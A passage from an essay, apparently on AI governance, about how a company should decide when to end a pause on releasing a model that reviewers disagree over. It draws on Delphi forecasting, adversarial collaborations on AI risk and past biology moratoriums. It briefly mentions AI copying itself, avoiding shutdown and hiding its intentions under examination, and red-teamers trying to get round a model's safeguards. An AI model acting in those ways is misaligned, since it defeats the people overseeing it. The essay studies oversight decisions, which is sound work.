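| Each of the eight | 0.1% | 1.5% | about 0.03% |
| Each of the two dissenters | 10% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.08% | 4.2% | about 0.5% |

If the company's limit is 1%, a successful attack settles the question of release, because all ten reviewers now put the risk above the limit. Their estimates still differ tenfold, but this no longer affects the decision. After a failed attack, the dissenters still put the risk above the limit, but the average estimate is below it. The company should probably also give more weight to whichever side predicted the result better. That would move the average to about 11.6% after a success and 0.26% after a failure, which makes the decision clearer in both cases.

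Reviewers who choose a test together may pick one that doesn't settle their disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a joint project by supporters of rival theories of consciousness, describes how people who insist on a test for which every theory makes a prediction may test a side issue. Reviewers of an AI model could easily do the same if they agreed to measure whether it can exploit a well-known software flaw when they disagree about whether it would attack a hospital.

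Some disputes may have no suitable test. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and expects the answers to come too late. If he is right, a company can use tests to settle narrower questions about a particular model, but it shouldn't make ending a pause depend on settling the larger question.

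### Private estimates

The best-known way to collect private estimates before and after a discussion is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Each expert sends an estimate and reasons to an organiser, who circulates them without names. The experts then revise their estimates, and the organiser repeats the process until the estimates stop changing. Anonymity lets experts disagree with their boss or change their minds without embarrassment.

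In an early trial of the Delphi method, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, a hundredfold gap like the one between the ten reviewers. The final answers ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether those numbers were right, and people sometimes converge because they are tired of being the odd one out. But in a 1999 review of the research, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 of 16 comparisons.

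Experts on AI have been harder to bring to agreement. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute took 80 superforecasters and 89 experts through four stages of deliberation about threats to humanity. At the end, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

When the experts' estimates stop changing but are still far apart, more discussion is unlikely to help and someone has to decide. The company should name that person before the pause begins. If it waits until the end, both sides will know which candidates agree with them, and they will argue about whom to choose instead of about the model.

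### Opponents who work together

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists on opposite sides of a dispute design the decisive tests together. This sometimes works very well. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. They designed new experiments together, with a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator, and found that much of the difference came from how they had given their instructions, which neither had realized mattered. Latham had explained the reasons for a goal when he assigned it, while Erez had only told people what the goal was.

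Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 87 scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations how they went. The 29 who replied had worked on 13 projects. About ten said they had changed their views, seven said they hadn't, and the other twelve gave more complicated answers. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the research was better for it, and serious quarrels were rare.

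Those results are probably too optimistic, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The scholars were also mostly studying questions that an experiment could answer. Even a clear test may not end a dispute. In 2025 supporters of two leading theories of consciousness published a joint study of 256 people's brain activity, having agreed beforehand what each theory predicted. Some important predictions of both theories failed, but both still have supporters. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have since tried using AI to help opponents work together, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

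In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the best-known attempt to settle disagreement about AI risk. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024). The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

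| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group lowered its estimate by a fifth, but many participants did not attribute changes in their estimates to the arguments they had heard. At the end, the two groups' median estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160.

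Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards and how quickly. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Their estimates of the risk over the next thousand years were surprisingly close, with the concerned giving a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics 30%.

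More general beliefs about how the world works lay behind this, and eight weeks is a short time to change such beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a cleverer species, such as humans, has often been fatal for others.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points. Many of the questions that mattered most to one group would have done little to persuade the other. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress in getting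 AI to pursue human goals, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI seeking power. A follow-up paper, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested a method for finding better questions, in which experts map out how possible events would change the probability of later ones.

The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and asked them about all of AI over most of a century. Reviewers judging one model and one kind of cyberattack have a much better chance of finding a test that matters to both sides. The sceptics' request for real demonstrations is also encouraging, since a company can sometimes provide one. But some of the ten reviewers probably share these participants' background beliefs, which no test of a single model will change, so a pause that can end only in agreement may never end. A company that had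 promised in April 2023 to pause until the two groups agreed would have been hardly any closer to restarting in June, after more than a thousand hours of their work.

### Three pauses in biology

Biologists have paused dangerous research several times while experts disagreed about it, and have usually managed to restart.

The first major pause concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

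About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Nearly all of them agreed to resume most of the work with physical and biological barriers, which would be stricter for experiments suspected to be more dangerous, and to keep postponing the most worrying experiments. The few who objected included the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. Agreeing how to work safely while they were unsure of the danger was much easier for the scientists than agreeing how dangerous the work was. The US government relaxed its rules over the following years as scientists gained experience.

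The H5N1 pause began after two teams altered a deadly strain of bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended publishing the studies without some of the details. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

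In January 2012, the leaders of the two teams and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year. In *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) explained that they had wanted time to describe the benefits and safeguards and to let governments review their policies. They resumed work only in countries with clear rules. The United States, the largest funder of flu research, didn't have such rules yet, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. Its health department issued a framework a month later.

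All 40 scientists who signed the letter ending the H5N1 researchers' pause thought that the benefits outweighed the risks. But nearly all of them had also signed the original announcement of the pause, which defended the research, so their agreement isn't surprising. MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* reports that an editorial in Nature said the question of risk and benefit was still not fully resolved. A company would make the same mistake if it let only the team that built a model vote on ending a pause.

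The longest of the three pauses began in October 2014, when the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. Government laboratories had mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and accidentally contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. These incidents didn't involve deliberately making viruses more dangerous, but they undermined confidence that anyone could do such work safely. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, though agency heads could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

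Scientists had already split into two opposing groups. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had credibly assessed the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of the two ferret studies, held that the research was essential and could be done safely. The government commissioned a risk-benefit analysis, and the national academies held two symposia. The government's advisers recommended ending the pause once a system of oversight was in place, and the government did so in December 2017, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts.

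| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 influenza | Gain-of-function funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A plan to put tumour-virus DNA in gut bacteria | Bird flu that spread between ferrets | Accidents at government laboratories |
| Planned length | Until scientists understood the hazards better | 60 days | Until the government adopted a new policy |
| Actual length | About 7 months | 1 year | 3 years and 2 months |
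| What ended it | Safety rules agreed at a conference | The researchers' own decision, once some countries had rules | A new government review process |
| Did experts agree? | Mostly, about the rules | Those who had paused did, but other scientists didn't | No |

Experts never agreed on how dangerous gain-of-function research was. In 2021, *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* still called for a more precise definition of which experiments should raise concern. In May 2025, the US government again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

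In all three cases, work restarted once somebody had written rules for it, and the scientists who still objected could not prevent it. These cases therefore support ending a pause when a checkable condition is met, such as having a review process in place. They are weaker evidence that restarting was wise, because rules can satisfy a written condition without making the work much safer. Some members of the Cambridge Working Group presumably feared this.

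### Could a pause become permanent?

All three of these pauses ended, but others haven't. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett pointed to moratoriums on human cloning and heritable gene editing, which have mostly become lasting bans. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear plants for three months. It then decided to abandon nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023.

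Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose an open-ended legal restriction that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. One reason was that developers might be unable to meet the condition for restarting. If they must prove that a model is safe, and a model could hide its intentions even under close examination, the proof might take decades. He also expected computing to keep getting cheaper during a pause, so ending it could produce a sudden jump in what AI can do. A longer pause would make the jump bigger and people more nervous about allowing it. He had no strong view on brief pauses, but thought a long one would deprive people of medical progress and wealth, and might need an oppressive world government to enforce it.

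Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, finds the fear that AI development would never restart after a pause "kind of crazy". Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares it to the fear of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as people think, they won't forget about it. She also sees no reason for people today to accept a huge risk just to stop later generations from making the decision for themselves.

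A pseudonymous writer on the same forum took the opposite side three weeks later. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on huge investment, that investors are easily frightened, and that a pause would probably make funding collapse, after which restarting would be difficult even if everyone wanted to.

I think Grace is right that a permanent halt is unlikely. Few people want human cloning, and Germany could get its electricity in other ways, but nothing else offers what advanced AI might. Barnett's own argument also partly supports her. If falling costs mean that only a world government could keep a pause going for decades, most pauses will probably collapse much sooner. But Grace is answering a fear that AI will never return, and even a 15-year delay would be a serious loss to people who might have benefited from AI. Wolajacy's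 argument is also more convincing as a prediction of a long delay than of a permanent one, since investors have come back to AI after earlier collapses.

These arguments concern a halt to the whole field. When a company pauses one model, it loses money every week and can end the pause whenever it likes, so the greater danger is that it restarts too soon. OpenAI, for example, kept for itself the decision of when to end its September training pause. Clear conditions for ending a pause therefore protect the dissenters as well as the people who want to resume work.

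### Ways to end a pause

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "red-lighting", or halting AI progress, from "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the paper, thinks that green-lighting makes an international agreement much harder to design. Countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets with whoever evaluates the models. He also warns that if a halt can't hold for long, people may need a way to approve further steps quite quickly. A company has the same reason to write its rule for ending a pause before the pause begins.

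The simplest rule is a fixed date, but managers could just wait for it, as they could with a veto that lapses after 30 days. A better version lets the pause expire unless someone produces new evidence for renewing it. This might be a worrying test result, or a newly discovered flaw in a test that everyone had relied on. A statement that the dissenters are still worried wouldn't count. The length of the pause then depends on how easy it is to renew. If each pause lasts 30 days and every renewal has the same chance r of succeeding, the average total length is:

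30 days / (1 − r)

The pause lasts 60 days on average if the chance of renewal is 50%, 300 days if it is 90%, and more than four years if it is 98%. Renewal can become a habit. For example, Congress set a disputed surveillance power in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then kept extending it until it lapsed in 2020.

Expiry also puts the burden of proof on the dissenters, who must find something new every month even though the company controls the model and the testing budget. The company can correct for this by letting the pause expire only if it has run the agreed test, shown the dissenters the results and answered their objections in writing. Otherwise, the pause should continue automatically.

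A partial restart is often better than either a full pause or a full release. The flu researchers resumed work only in countries with suitable rules, and US officials exempted 10 of the 21 projects that the 2014 funding pause had stopped. An AI company could let its staff use a model on computers without internet access, then offer it to a few hundred vetted customers, and only later release it to everyone. Each step produces limited evidence about the next, because a model that behaves well with vetted customers may still help a criminal. A series of small steps could also lead to a full release that nobody would have approved all at once. The company should therefore state in advance what results it needs at each stage, and be willing to go back a stage if it doesn't get them.

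When the two sides can't agree on whether a condition has been met, an outside tie-breaker can decide. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried something like this in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research and prominent scientists publicly disagreed about whether it was safe. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, later extended it, and appointed a board of local residents who didn't work in the field. The board heard both sides over several months. Although the scientists still disagreed, it unanimously recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond the national rules, and the council agreed in early 1977.

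An AI company would probably want a tie-breaker with more technical knowledge than a board of residents, who would struggle to interpret a model's test logs in a month. It should choose someone with no stake in the release, give them the same evidence as the reviewers, and ask narrow questions, such as whether the attack on the replica hospital was a fair test and whether it failed. Those are much easier to answer than whether the model is safe, which ten specialists couldn't agree on.

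For the ten reviewers, the company could combine these rules by pausing the release for 30 days and giving the outside experts the first two weeks to attack the model. If the experts succeeded, the model would stay unreleased until the company had built better safeguards and the experts had failed to get round them. If the experts failed, the company would offer the model to vetted customers on day 30, unless the dissenters could point to something the experts had missed. A security specialist whom both sides had accepted before the pause would have a week to rule on any such claim. The dissenters might still put the risk of a full release at 2.5% and could record that estimate, but repeating it would no longer be enough to delay the limited release.
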